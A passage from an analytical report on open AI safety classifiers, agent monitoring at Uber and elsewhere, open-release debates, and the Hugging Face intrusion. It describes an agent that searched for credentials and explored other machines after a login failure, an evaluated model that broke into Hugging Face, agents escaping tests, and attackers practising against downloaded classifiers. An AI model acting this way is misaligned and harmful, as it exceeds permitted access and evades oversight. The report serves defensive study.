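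The improvement in calibration is more convincing. UniGuard's expected calibration error on ATBench was 0.079, compared with 0.336 for AgentDoG and 0.492 for the model it started from. A developer could therefore rely more on its confidence scores when deciding which cases to send to a person, though a well-calibrated classifier can still give wrong verdicts. Pham and colleagues caution that their synthetic records may be simpler than real ones, and they don't claim that UniGuard will work with new kinds of tools or harm.

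### Checking an agent while it works

Most of these tests use finished trajectories, but a classifier has to run during the task to protect anyone. The Shanghai laboratory tested AgentDoG 1.5 on OpenClaw, an open agent that works across a user's files and applications. The laboratory's software collected the trajectory as the agent worked and released the final reply only if the classifier judged the trajectory safe. The laboratory chose to check just before the final reply because a long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and checking each one would slow the agent down. Most agent software also lets developers add a check at that point.

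The table shows how many unsafe replies still reached the user.

| Test | No classifier | Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama Guard 3 8B | AgentDoG 1.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful financial actions | 9 of 16 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Leaks of hidden prompts and tool details | 109 of 260 | 109 | 109 | 70 |
| Leaks of private or dangerous content | 33 of 35 | 32 | 14 | 15 |

AgentDoG was clearly better than Llama Guard 3 on the largest test. On the other two, Llama Guard 3 did about as well, although it had caught only 4% of unsafe trajectories on ATBench. In those two tests, the harm was visible in the final reply, which is the kind of text Llama Guard was built to classify.

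These results don't include how often each classifier blocked a harmless reply, so one that blocked everything would have scored a perfect zero. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes the delay as practical because the first token appears in under a second, but the 4-billion-parameter model generates roughly 400 or more tokens before it finishes its verdict. At the reported speeds, that takes about 8 to 11 seconds, while Llama Guard 3 takes a fraction of a second.

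The bigger problem is that the check comes too late for many kinds of harm. The laboratory limited the test to cases where blocking the reply could still prevent harm, and it acknowledges that the method can't undo what the agent has already done. All three $9,999 transfers would have gone through before the classifier ran, so blocking the reply would only keep the user from hearing about them.

### Checking one tool call

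IBM's Granite Guardian has a narrower check that developers can run before a tool executes. It looks for function calls with what IBM calls "syntax or semantic errors", given the user's request and the available tools. The developer passes in the list of tools along with the call, according to *GraniteGuardian*, Mozilla.ai's guide to using the model. The classifier should flag a call that gives a refund tool a customer's name instead of the order number it expects, or one that refunds a different order from the one the user mentioned.

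IBM reports that *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* has a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on this task without written reasoning, up from 0.74 for the previous version. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty calls the model judges correctly and the share of sound calls it judges correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. At 0.79, the model could misjudge roughly one call in five of each kind, which would mean several errors in a task with dozens of calls.

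Granite Guardian's check on function calls mainly tests whether the agent writes the call correctly. If a user asks for a $9,999 transfer and the agent writes a correct call for $9,999, the check finds nothing to flag, however many times this happens.

### Two tiers at Uber

Uber reviewed more than 200,000 agent sessions a day in 2026, across 30,000 laptops and remote development machines, according to Hu and colleagues. The State of AI quotes a lower figure from Uber's chief technology officer, more than 50,000 sessions a day.

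*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the talk, describes the system. Once an hour, a small program on each computer reads the files that coding agents leave behind and reconstructs what the user asked, what the agent reasoned and which tools it called. The sessions then go through a cascade like the ones developers use for chat. A fast model screens every session and closes those that look clearly harmless. A slower model investigates the rest, and can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policy.

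The published tests used two closed models as classifiers, GPT-4o for screening and Claude Sonnet 4 for investigating. Uber's public *ADR* repository includes the monitoring program, the detector and the benchmark under the Apache 2.0 licence, but not the component that blocks unsafe actions or the one that searches for new attacks. The release is useful as a framework, but it provides little evidence of how well an open-weight classifier would do the same job.

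On Uber's benchmark of 302 tasks, the system caught 28 of 42 attacks and flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks. LlamaFirewall, an open-source tool from Meta that used Llama Guard 3 in this test, caught 8 attacks and flagged 40 harmless tasks. When Li and colleagues removed the fast screen and investigated every task, the system caught about 80% of attacks instead of 67%, but it also raised two false alarms and costs rose by 29%. The screen was meant to let almost no attacks through, but it apparently missed several.

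Zero false alarms in 260 tasks is a good result, but a system that raises false alarms on 1% of tasks in the long run would achieve it about 7% of the time. At 200,000 sessions a day, a 1% rate would mean around 2,000 false alarms.

Of the live alerts that reached human analysts, 34% were real problems, 17% were correct detections of harmless activity such as Uber's own security tests, and 49% were false positives, often from complicated work on large codebases. Getting about half of these alerts right is respectable when attacks are so rare. However, Li and colleagues don't give the total number of alerts, so nobody outside Uber can calculate the false positive rate. They also don't estimate how many attacks the system missed in live use. The paper describes a period when Uber had just over 10,000 sessions a day, and the later talk gives no accuracy figures for the twentyfold higher volume.

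### Should permissions come first?

There is a strong case against using classifiers as the main safeguard for agents. A permission tool such as Cedar can block a forbidden call before it runs, even if cleverly worded text in a résumé led the agent to attempt it. A classifier often gives its estimate after the call has run.

Uber's experience supports this view. Its most common serious problem was agents sending passwords and other credentials outside the company, and the credentials had often leaked by the time the detector raised an alert. Uber therefore added a simple check that blocks prompts containing strings that resemble credentials before they leave. Of the 212 strings it flagged, 206 were real credentials. The detector was also weakest against abuse of permissions, catching only one of the five such attacks in the benchmark. That is a very small sample, but tighter permissions directly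 address this kind of attack.

Asking a person to approve each action is a poor substitute. Hu and colleagues found that some employees approved more than 50 actions in a session, and that many others regularly let agents run without either approval or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage an agent can do.

*AgentDoG 1.5* objects that rules applied at individual checkpoints can miss failures that emerge only over several tool calls. This is true of a rule that checks each transfer separately, but a rule that limits the total an agent may send in a day would stop the second $9,999 transfer without a classifier. However, someone has to anticipate the pattern to write such a rule, and it would also stop a company from paying three genuine invoices of $9,999. A classifier that had read the invoices might recognize that they were genuine.

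Context seems to help. Li and colleagues found that the investigating model caught 67% of attacks with access to the tools' source code and 57% without it. They also found that pattern-matching worked for credentials but failed on attacks that required understanding what a tool does. Permissions are often too broad to help, because Uber's agents run commands with the employee's own access rights. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't log in because a certificate had expired. Instead of asking the user to log in again, it searched for credentials, found the keys to other machines and started exploring those machines. It had no good reason to do this, even though the employee may have been entitled to.

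But a classifier can infer intent only when the trajectory contains evidence of it. If a user splits a payment into three to avoid a review and never tells the agent why, the record looks like that of an honest customer with three bills.

NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* treats an agent as a system of identity controls, guardrails and logs that needs protection in layers. The evidence so far favours making permissions the first layer and giving the agent narrower rights than the person it works for, at least for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse. A classifier can then look for misuse of the actions those permissions allow. Given current error rates, it would be safer for the classifier to pause a payment for a person to review than to decide alone whether it goes through.

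## Why release safety tools openly, and who argues for it?

Supporters of open release make five main arguments: outsiders can test the tools, users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, small organisations get protection they couldn't build themselves, communities can adapt the tools to their own languages and norms, and one developer's fix can help everyone. The evidence is strongest for the first three. Many organisations that make this case also want governments to leave open general-purpose models alone, which is a separate question.

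### Five arguments for openness

A safety filter can affect what millions of people read or ask, and the people it wrongly blocks rarely learn why. If the weights are public, anyone can run the filter on as many examples as they like and publish the results. Much of what outsiders know about classifiers' mistakes comes from such tests, including those by Young and by Stranisci and colleagues. Some research, such as Na's probe of a classifier's hidden state, also needs access to the model's internals.

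The second argument is privacy. The messages that most need checking are often very private, such as a patient's account of abuse. An organisation that runs a classifier on its own machines doesn't have to send these messages to another company, although it still has to keep those machines secure. It also decides when to change the classifier, which François and colleagues argue reduces the risk from unexpected model updates. If a hosted classifier changes without notice, the same threshold may block far more or far fewer messages than before.

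The case for helping small organisations rests partly on what happened to customers of Smyte, a start-up that scanned content for abuse and spam. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025) reports that Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal. Discord, one of those customers, then had to build its own tools. Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, told Platformer that companies such as Snap and Reddit had already built the same tools but kept them private.

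An open licence can prevent a repeat of this. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls gpt-oss-safeguard a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", and the Apache licence is irrevocable. But the licence doesn't oblige anyone to maintain the model, and running it takes hardware and staff. According to François (2025), in *ROOST in Review*, small and mid-size safety teams are already overloaded, so some may not have time to set up a free tool.

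The fourth argument is that no single set of rules suits everyone. François and colleagues say that existing harm taxonomies often miss differences between communities and probably give too much weight to the views of AI developers. With an open classifier, a community can write its own policy or fine-tune the weights on examples in its own language. The results so far are mixed. Even with multilingual training data, AfriGuard performs worse in African languages than in English, and HaloGuard performs worse in Indic languages than in English. Communities can use open classifiers to try to close these gaps, but they still need good data and people to label it.

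Finally, supporters hope that shared safety tools will improve as shared security software has. Platformer says that companies in the 1980s mostly wrote their own security software, then adopted open tools such as Snort, which detects network intrusions, and OpenSSL, which encrypts data in transit. Attackers could read the code too, but more people looked for flaws and more companies could afford protection. François and colleagues quote CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which reports a general consensus that open security tools help defenders more than they help attackers.

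The comparison works well for governance frameworks, which are ordinary software. When NVIDIA fixed a bug that could make NeMo Guardrails treat a failed check as a pass, everyone who installed the new version got the repair. A classifier's mistakes are harder to fix because correcting one usually means more training, which can change other verdicts, and copies people have already downloaded stay as they were. People may also disagree about whether a verdict was a mistake, because they apply different rules.

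### A specialised tool: Mila's suicide prevention classifier

On 9 July 2026, the Montreal research institute Mila released a test version of a classifier meant to stop chatbots from encouraging young people to kill themselves. Mila (2026) argues that general-purpose filters cover broad categories of harm and can miss coded language or users who are testing a chatbot's limits.

General filters can also be too sensitive. *MindGuard* (2026), a paper on classifiers for mental-health conversations, finds that general filters often fail to distinguish therapeutic discussion from situations that need escalation. Someone who describes a past crisis, or a friend's, may need the chatbot to continue the conversation. The MindGuard and Mila teams both offer specialised alternatives, so they have an interest in finding fault with general filters. MindGuard assesses the user's messages in light of the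 whole conversation, while Mila's classifier assesses the chatbot's replies one at a time.

ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes Mila's classifier as a fine-tuned BERT model, a small encoder. The classifier flags replies that encourage suicide or related self-harm, or that give instructions for suicide. It runs on an ordinary CPU and generates no reasoning text, so a developer can add it to a chatbot at little cost and without sending users' conversations elsewhere. The developer can also choose the balance between missed violations and false alarms.

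The classifier had an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples that Mila had kept out of training. On a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded cases, its recall was about 0.89, so it missed roughly one violation in nine. The second result is probably the better guide, because the synthetic test may partly measure whether the classifier has learned the style of its training data. ROOST acknowledges that Mila still has to make sure the training data works for real chatbot replies.

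ROOST also reports that the classifier has consistently higher recall on suicide assistance than general-purpose classifiers, but the announcement gives no false positive rates for this comparison. Developers can measure these rates themselves because the weights are available under the Apache 2.0 licence.

Checking one reply at a time is a serious limitation because a reply's meaning can depend on the question. "Yes, that should be enough" could answer a question about a recipe or one about an overdose. Specialists, clinicians and Canadian suicide helplines raised such problems during development. Mila plans later versions that use the wider conversation, and says the tool does not replace crisis support, professional care or human review.

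Mila also published the prompts it used to generate the training data. They let outsiders see what the classifier learned to treat as a violation, which the weights alone would not show. This is useful because the two announcements describe the tool differently. ROOST mentions only encouragement and instructions, while Mila says the tool can also help detect replies that fail to handle a young person's mental-health risk with appropriate care. A developer could use the prompts and a few test replies to check whether the classifier flags a reply that is merely cold or dismissive.

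A helpline in another country could rewrite the prompts, generate examples in its own language and retrain the classifier. ROOST says the method is designed to allow this, but the multilingual version is still only planned.

### The Columbia Convening and ROOST

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics funded and hosted the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. It followed six weeks of preparatory work and brought together more than 45 researchers and practitioners. The hosts had already argued for openness in October 2023, when they coordinated an open letter, eventually signed by more than 1,800 people, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety.

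In their proceedings, François and colleagues conclude that openness can make AI safer through independent scrutiny, local control and oversight by people from different cultures. François's co-authors worked for companies that release open models, including Meta, Mistral and Google DeepMind, but also for universities and for the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of the industry. The group also criticises the use of AI in warfare and the release of systems that aren't ready, so the proceedings are not simply a defence of the companies involved.

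However, the participants concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill, and left advanced attacks by capable adversaries for separate discussion. This suited a meeting about tools for ordinary developers, but the proceedings can't settle whether openness makes AI safer overall, because some of the strongest objections to open models concern those adversaries.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) grew out of the same institute at Columbia and launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. It had raised more than $27 million, according to Bloomberg's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025), to cover its first four years, according to The Verge. Its founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several philanthropic organisations (ROOST, 2025).

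Camille François, first author of the convening's proceedings, is ROOST's founding president, and co-author Juliet Shen is its head of product. The convening and ROOST are therefore better seen as one effort than as two independent endorsements of openness.

The partners have practical reasons to support ROOST. Discord and Roblox need moderation tools and can save money by sharing the work. OpenAI and Google can support common safety tools without releasing their most valuable models. Platformer noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap were missing at the launch. It also noted that ROOST would supply tools but let platforms write their own content rules. That freedom probably makes it easier for companies with very different rules to cooperate.

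In its first year, ROOST released or announced the moderation tools Osprey and Coop and helped OpenAI release gpt-oss-safeguard. It also set up a committee of technical leaders from across the field to guide its design decisions. Anyone can join the ROOST Model Community, which launched alongside gpt-oss-safeguard and gives developers and researchers a place to compare and improve open safety models. The community now includes Mila's classifier.

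François also reported that some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable. Open tools can remain available for years after people stop maintaining them, and François said ROOST had revived some important unmaintained projects.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Hugging Face and Mistral. The members' contributions include several tools covered earlier, such as NeMo Guardrails, Shieldstral, Cedar and Uber's ADR. The Alliance also promotes open general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, as tools for cyber defence.

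NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks policymakers to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It argues that blanket restrictions on the most capable open models would weaken defenders and leave everyone dependent on a few closed providers. It also asks governments and companies to fund shared datasets, attack simulators and tests. The statement concedes that people can misuse open models or weaken their safeguards, but argues that closed models also carry risks and that determined attackers will look for powerful AI anyway.

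The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, joined at the launch. Its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) is more specific about the risks. Developers can't control weights once they release them, and modified versions can be hard to trace. The foundation adds that "openness alone does not guarantee trust". It also asks policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation, a request that concerns competition between AI companies more than safety.

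Members have commercial reasons to support this programme. NVIDIA sells the chips that organisations need to run their own models. Its August update describes how the security company CrowdStrike is fine-tuning an NVIDIA model for cyber defence, and how Cisco has built a governance tool on NVIDIA's software for restricting agents. These interests help explain why the Alliance presents open safety tools and open general-purpose models as a single cause, even though a government could fund open classifiers and still restrict the release of the most capable general models. The commercial interests don't refute the members' arguments, and some of the tools are useful whatever NVIDIA gains from them.

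Cawley (2026) points out in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not join the alliance at its launch. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company stayed out over concern about people turning open-weight models into weapons. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models.

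The three companies do support some shared security work. A month earlier, all three had joined Akrites, a Linux Foundation project to find and fix flaws in important open-source software (Linux Foundation, 2026). OpenAI and Google also helped found ROOST. The main disagreement among these companies seems to be about releasing powerful general models, not about sharing safety tools.

Some sympathetic observers disliked NVIDIA's control of the Alliance. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the group. On 2 September, five weeks after its launch, the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which promises neutral governance. The move should make it easier for NVIDIA's competitors to contribute. The foundation had already argued for open models, so the move doesn't make the Alliance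 neutral about them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The Alliance's main example is an attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face, which the company described in its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026. An AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines. It then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. It gained access to some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that it had altered public models or datasets.

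Hugging Face noticed the attack through a monitoring system that uses language models to pick out suspicious signals. Its staff then wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and establish what the attacker had done. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

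On 21 July, OpenAI said that one of its models had carried out the attack. The attack happened while OpenAI was evaluating the model, according to documents collected by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Delangue said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

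The incident is good evidence that defenders can need a capable model that they control. Commercial filters blocked legitimate work at a bad time, and an open model did that work while keeping the credentials private. Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The incident also shows that closed weights don't prevent a model from attacking someone, although they might still keep other people from using it for attacks.

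Supporters of the Alliance have exaggerated the role of open models in the Hugging Face attack. The Linux Foundation describes defenders who faced "an imminent cyberattack" and could fix the problem only because they had open models. NVIDIA says that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse and contain the attack. According to Hugging Face, the attacker was already inside, and the company used GLM-5.2 for the forensic analysis. The company contained the attack by closing the vulnerable code paths, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. The analysis probably helped by identifying which credentials the attacker had touched, but Hugging Face doesn't say in its disclosure that containment would have failed without it.

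The incident provides little evidence about open safety classifiers, because Hugging Face needed a general model to analyse an attack, not a classifier to judge content. A safety filter blocked the analysis by mistake, and an open classifier could have made the same mistake, since an attack log looks the same whether a defender or the attacker submits it. The providers could have avoided the lockout without releasing any weights, by verifying security teams and giving them looser filters. That would have solved only half the problem, because the credentials would still have left Hugging Face's machines.

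Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test, before an attack happens, a model they can run themselves. It also says that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### SAFE: sharing incidents as well as tools

In August, after this attack and others in which AI agents escaped from tests, the Alliance published a draft plan for reporting them. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses involving both open and closed systems, look for repeated failures and publish recommendations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which aviation workers confidentially report safety problems.

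Under the draft, members would have to report an AI system that broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. A company couldn't excuse itself by saying the agent believed it was in a simulation. Members would also preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and other evidence. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive report the main deadlines.

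| Step | Proposed deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

If SAFE worked, it would strengthen the argument about shared fixes, because an agent failure at one company could lead to a test, detection rule or machine-readable policy that others could use. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists possible recommendations for agents that reach real systems by mistake, such as blocking network access by default and stopping an agent automatically when it is unclear what the agent may do.

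Members would be taking a legal risk, however, because Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour to protect companies that voluntarily disclose damaging details. Pilots who report unintentional violations to the aviation system can usually avoid penalties, which gives them a reason to be candid. NVIDIA's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. Few companies, though, are likely to have tested that willingness by sharing a report that could lead to a lawsuit.

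Membership may be a bigger problem. Cybersecurity Dive points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents, belongs to the Alliance. SAFE could still learn from the victims, and Hugging Face helped write the draft. But a victim can't supply the agent's original instructions or explain why the test environment failed to contain it. The draft would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers", so they couldn't use SAFE to make an outside company report. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still lists SAFE as a proposal open for comment.

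### Open weights, hidden rules

A company can release a classifier without publishing the rules it enforces. In Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), Giada Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee welcome gpt-oss-safeguard but object that OpenAI has not published the policies and examples that guide its own safety systems. They write that "transparency has reached the technical layer, but not yet the normative one". This criticism comes from a partner, since Hugging Face hosts the model and helped organise an event to promote it.

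Suppose ChatGPT refuses to discuss a novel about suicide. A user could download gpt-oss-safeguard, write a policy and see how the model applies it to the same conversation. The result wouldn't show whether OpenAI's own policy forbids the discussion or its classifier misread that policy. The user would also be testing a different classifier, because OpenAI's internal tool is Safety Reasoner, which did better than gpt-oss-safeguard in the company's own multi-policy test. ROOST, however, says the release lets people study a moderation model that is currently in use.

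Developers who bring their own policy don't need OpenAI's rules and may prefer a tool that comes without them. The missing rules matter more to people who use OpenAI's products and to researchers who want to know whether the company treats those users fairly.

Companies also have reasons for secrecy. Someone who knows exactly what a rule forbids can write a message that narrowly avoids breaking it. The mental-health company SonderMind (2026) released test conversations that clinicians had reviewed, but withheld its guardrail prompts and monitoring settings to protect its system. This is a fair reason to keep some details private, such as the exact phrases that trigger a check, but a weaker reason to hide the general rule, since people can't easily challenge a decision without knowing its basis. Mila's release of its data-generation prompts suggests that developers can sometimes publish quite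 a lot, even on a dangerous subject.

Pistilli and Kaffee propose several measures that releasing weights does not achieve by itself: shared lists of risks, public registries of safeguards that communities have developed, and tests that include ordinary users as well as experts. They also want people outside the companies to have a say in governing the tools, which releasing weights does not ensure either.

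### Does anyone check?

Public access improves safety only if somebody uses it. OpenSSL, one of the open security tools that Platformer praises, contained the serious Heartbleed flaw for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014, even though anyone could have read the code.

Hu, Young, Stranisci and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all tested safety classifiers that other organisations had released, and they found problems that the makers' headline scores didn't show. Their work is good evidence against the claim that nobody will examine openly released tools. But researchers tend to test the famous models. Llama Guard 3 appears in many studies, while the published figures for OpenGuardrails and Mila's classifier come mainly from their developers and partners. A small organisation that picks a lesser-known tool may be the first outsider to test it.

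Finding a fault doesn't repair it either. Stranisci and colleagues reported that Qwen3Guard had flagged a sentence about examining a wart. Alibaba could retrain the model in response, or someone else could fine-tune a copy. But each website that uses the classifier would keep flagging that sentence until it learned about the new version, tested it against its own policy and installed it.

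## What are the risks of releasing them openly?

Releasing a classifier openly makes it easier to learn how to evade it and harder to prevent its misuse. Someone running a dangerous model can also choose not to use the classifier at all. Other common objections, such as that many services will share the same blind spots, apply to closed classifiers too. Classifiers for images of child sexual abuse are a special case because nobody can lawfully publish the test data, so their developers are trying arrangements between open and closed release.

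### Practising against a downloaded copy

Someone who wants a forbidden request to pass can download a classifier and search for its mistakes, as a researcher would, but keep the results private instead of publishing them. A downloaded copy allows unlimited attempts in private, whereas the company running a hosted service receives every attempt and may notice the pattern and close the account. Young's tests showed that classifiers make many mistakes, especially on unfamiliar prompts.

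Supporters of openness often reply that secrecy is a poor defence. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, cite the broad consensus in computer security that relying solely on secrecy does more harm than good, because adversaries find the weaknesses anyway. Secrecy can still be useful alongside other defences, so this consensus doesn't imply that everything should be published.

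Their article also defends publishing how well a classifier performs, which is less risky than releasing its weights. An attacker who reads that a classifier misses a third of coded messages learns that a gap exists, but one who has the weights can check whether the classifier misses a particular message.

A company that uses public weights can still keep its blocking threshold private. An attacker whose message scores 0.45 then doesn't know whether the service blocks at 0.3 or 0.5. But a message that scores 0.02 will pass at almost any sensible threshold, so this secrecy helps only with borderline cases. If the classifier reads its rules from the prompt, keeping those rules private probably helps more, since the same message can get different verdicts under different rules. Even then, most companies' rules on bomb-making are likely to be similar, and an attacker can write a plausible version.

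Fine-tuning on private examples also makes a company's copy differ from the public one, though it starts from the same weights and presumably keeps many of the same weaknesses. Retraining can fix known weaknesses, but if the developer publishes the new version, attackers can download it and look for new ones.

Layered checks are the best defence. Someone who has practised against the public classifier still has to get past the main model's own training, any private filters, and rules that flag suspicious accounts. A service that relies on one public classifier has only the model's training as a further barrier. That may be acceptable for a homework assistant, which few people would work hard to defeat. A company worried about biological weapons has good reason to keep at least one filter's weights private, and OpenAI kept Safety Reasoner private when it released gpt-oss-safeguard.

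### A filter that the user can switch off

Customers can't remove a filter that a company runs on its own machines, but a filter for a downloaded model runs only if the user installs it. Someone who wants help with a weapon won't install it, and leaving it out takes no skill.

François and colleagues, in the Columbia proceedings, describe a growing recognition that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model, and they use this to argue for more open safety tools. It also follows that whoever controls the system controls its safety. The proceedings compare a general-purpose AI system to a hammer, which can cause injury through carelessness or malice. A filter may prevent many of the careless harms, but a malicious user who controls the system can remove it.

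Honest operators also have reasons to remove the classifier. OpenAI says that in some of its launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. A start-up that used the same share would need about 19% more computing power than it would without safety reasoning. Small classifiers use much less, but they still add delay and false alarms, and a team under pressure may remove them.

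A developer can also change a hosted filter after launch. OpenAI often starts a new model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in practice. If the developer of an open-weight model discovers a new danger after release, it can publish a stricter filter, but it can't install that filter on other people's machines.

These risks don't justify withholding the filter, because attackers would still have the same unfiltered model and honest developers would have less protection. Companies that host open models can also run a filter themselves, so their customers can't switch it off.

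When deciding whether to release a model, a developer should judge the danger of deliberate misuse as though the safety classifier didn't exist, because the people who most worry the developer will run the model without it. The developer might still conclude that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or that its benefits outweigh the harm, but releasing a classifier alongside the model doesn't support either conclusion.

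### Any rule, including a bad one

OpenAI says developers can give gpt-oss-safeguard "any policy, including ones they write themselves or draw from other sources", and can use it to label content for purposes other than safety. A government ministry could, for example, use it to flag complaints about the police.

The need for human readers used to limit this kind of censorship somewhat. Reading a million messages a day at 30 seconds each takes about 8,300 hours of work, which requires more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A small classifier that needs one forward pass per message could probably do the same work on one or a few graphics processors.

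Wrongly flagged messages are less of a problem for a government that wants people to keep quiet than for an ordinary company. In the earlier example of a million messages a day, only about 2% of the flagged messages were harmful, a rate at which most businesses would find automatic blocking intolerable. Such a government may not mind blocking dozens of harmless messages for every one it meant to catch. The people it wrongly silences may become more cautious too.

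The software can be used for surveillance by recording the author's name and letting the message through, so that nobody notices. Well-meant monitoring can have a similar effect. In their article on model cards, François and colleagues warn that overly aggressive detection of self-harm can put vulnerable young people under surveillance when they are looking for support.

It is hard to know how often people use open classifiers in these ways, because someone who runs one on their own machines doesn't have to tell the developer. A hosted provider could inspect its customers' policies and turn some customers away. The Apache licence allows use for any purpose, and a stricter licence is unlikely to deter a security service.

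The best reply is that censors don't need a safety classifier. They can use lists of forbidden words or prompt a general-purpose open model to judge each message, a task the better models in Hu's tests did fairly well. Withholding safety classifiers would therefore only make a determined government's censorship somewhat slower and less accurate.

This reply gets weaker as open classifiers improve, because whatever makes them better than general models for a platform's moderators also makes them better for a censor. Developers can't easily separate the two uses. For example, a charity that writes its own policy for refugees' messages in Farsi needs a classifier that can apply a custom policy to Farsi text, and the authorities the refugees fled need the same thing to censor messages.

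### When filters miss the same things

Suppose a service runs two filters and blocks anything that either one flags. Each filter misses 9.5% of harmful messages, as the smaller HaloGuard did on its makers' benchmarks. If the filters' mistakes are independent, about 0.9% of harmful messages (0.095 × 0.095) get past both. If the second filter is a copy of the first, 9.5% still get through.

Real pairs usually fall somewhere in between. If p is the share that each filter misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

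p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation (ρ) | Missed by both filters | Out of 1,000 harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.9% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 52 |
| 1 (identical) | 9.5% | 95 |

Even a modest correlation of 0.2 between the filters' misses nearly triples the number of harmful messages that get past both. Independence also increases false positives. If each filter wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless messages and those mistakes are also independent, the pair wrongly flags 8.4%.

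*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that combining classifiers helps only to the extent that their errors differ, which it describes as one of the older results in the field. The paper finds that work on safeguards for language models combines classifiers without measuring whether their errors differ. It adds that an attacker who exploits a weakness shared by all the filters can defeat the whole set with the same effort as defeating one.

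Language models tend to make the same mistakes, at least on some tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

The 15 models were answering legal questions, not acting as safety classifiers, and a service doesn't have to combine its filters by majority vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a rule that blocks whatever any filter flags can catch much more harm than a vote. But it also raises more false alarms. Fifteen independent filters that each flagged 4.3% of harmless messages would together flag about 48% of them.

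Classifiers trained from the same teacher model may miss the same harmful prompts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues, who trained small classifiers on Llama Guard 3's verdicts, call the teacher "a ceiling" whose blind spots the students inherit. Of 5,761 harmful prompts, the teacher missed 1,520 and an encoder trained on its labels missed 1,319. If those misses were independent, about 6% of the prompts would get past both models. If the teacher also missed every prompt the encoder missed, 23% would get past both, and adding the teacher to the encoder would catch nothing new.

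Llama Guard 3's tendency to assign only one category to an unsafe prompt clearly passed to a small generative student model trained on its labels. Llama Guard 3 labelled 25,997 prompts in the commercially usable training data unsafe, and assigned more than one category to only 13 of them. The generative student never assigned two categories to a prompt in the entire test. Student models with a separate score for each category sometimes did, so a student's design can partly prevent it from inheriting such a tendency.

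All the models also did badly on harmful advice. The teacher and a network of about four million parameters each caught only around 14% of it. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame their definition of the category, because models of such different sizes failed. That may be right, but every student had learned from the same teacher's labels, so the students would probably have failed in much the same way if the definition had been clear but the teacher had misunderstood it.

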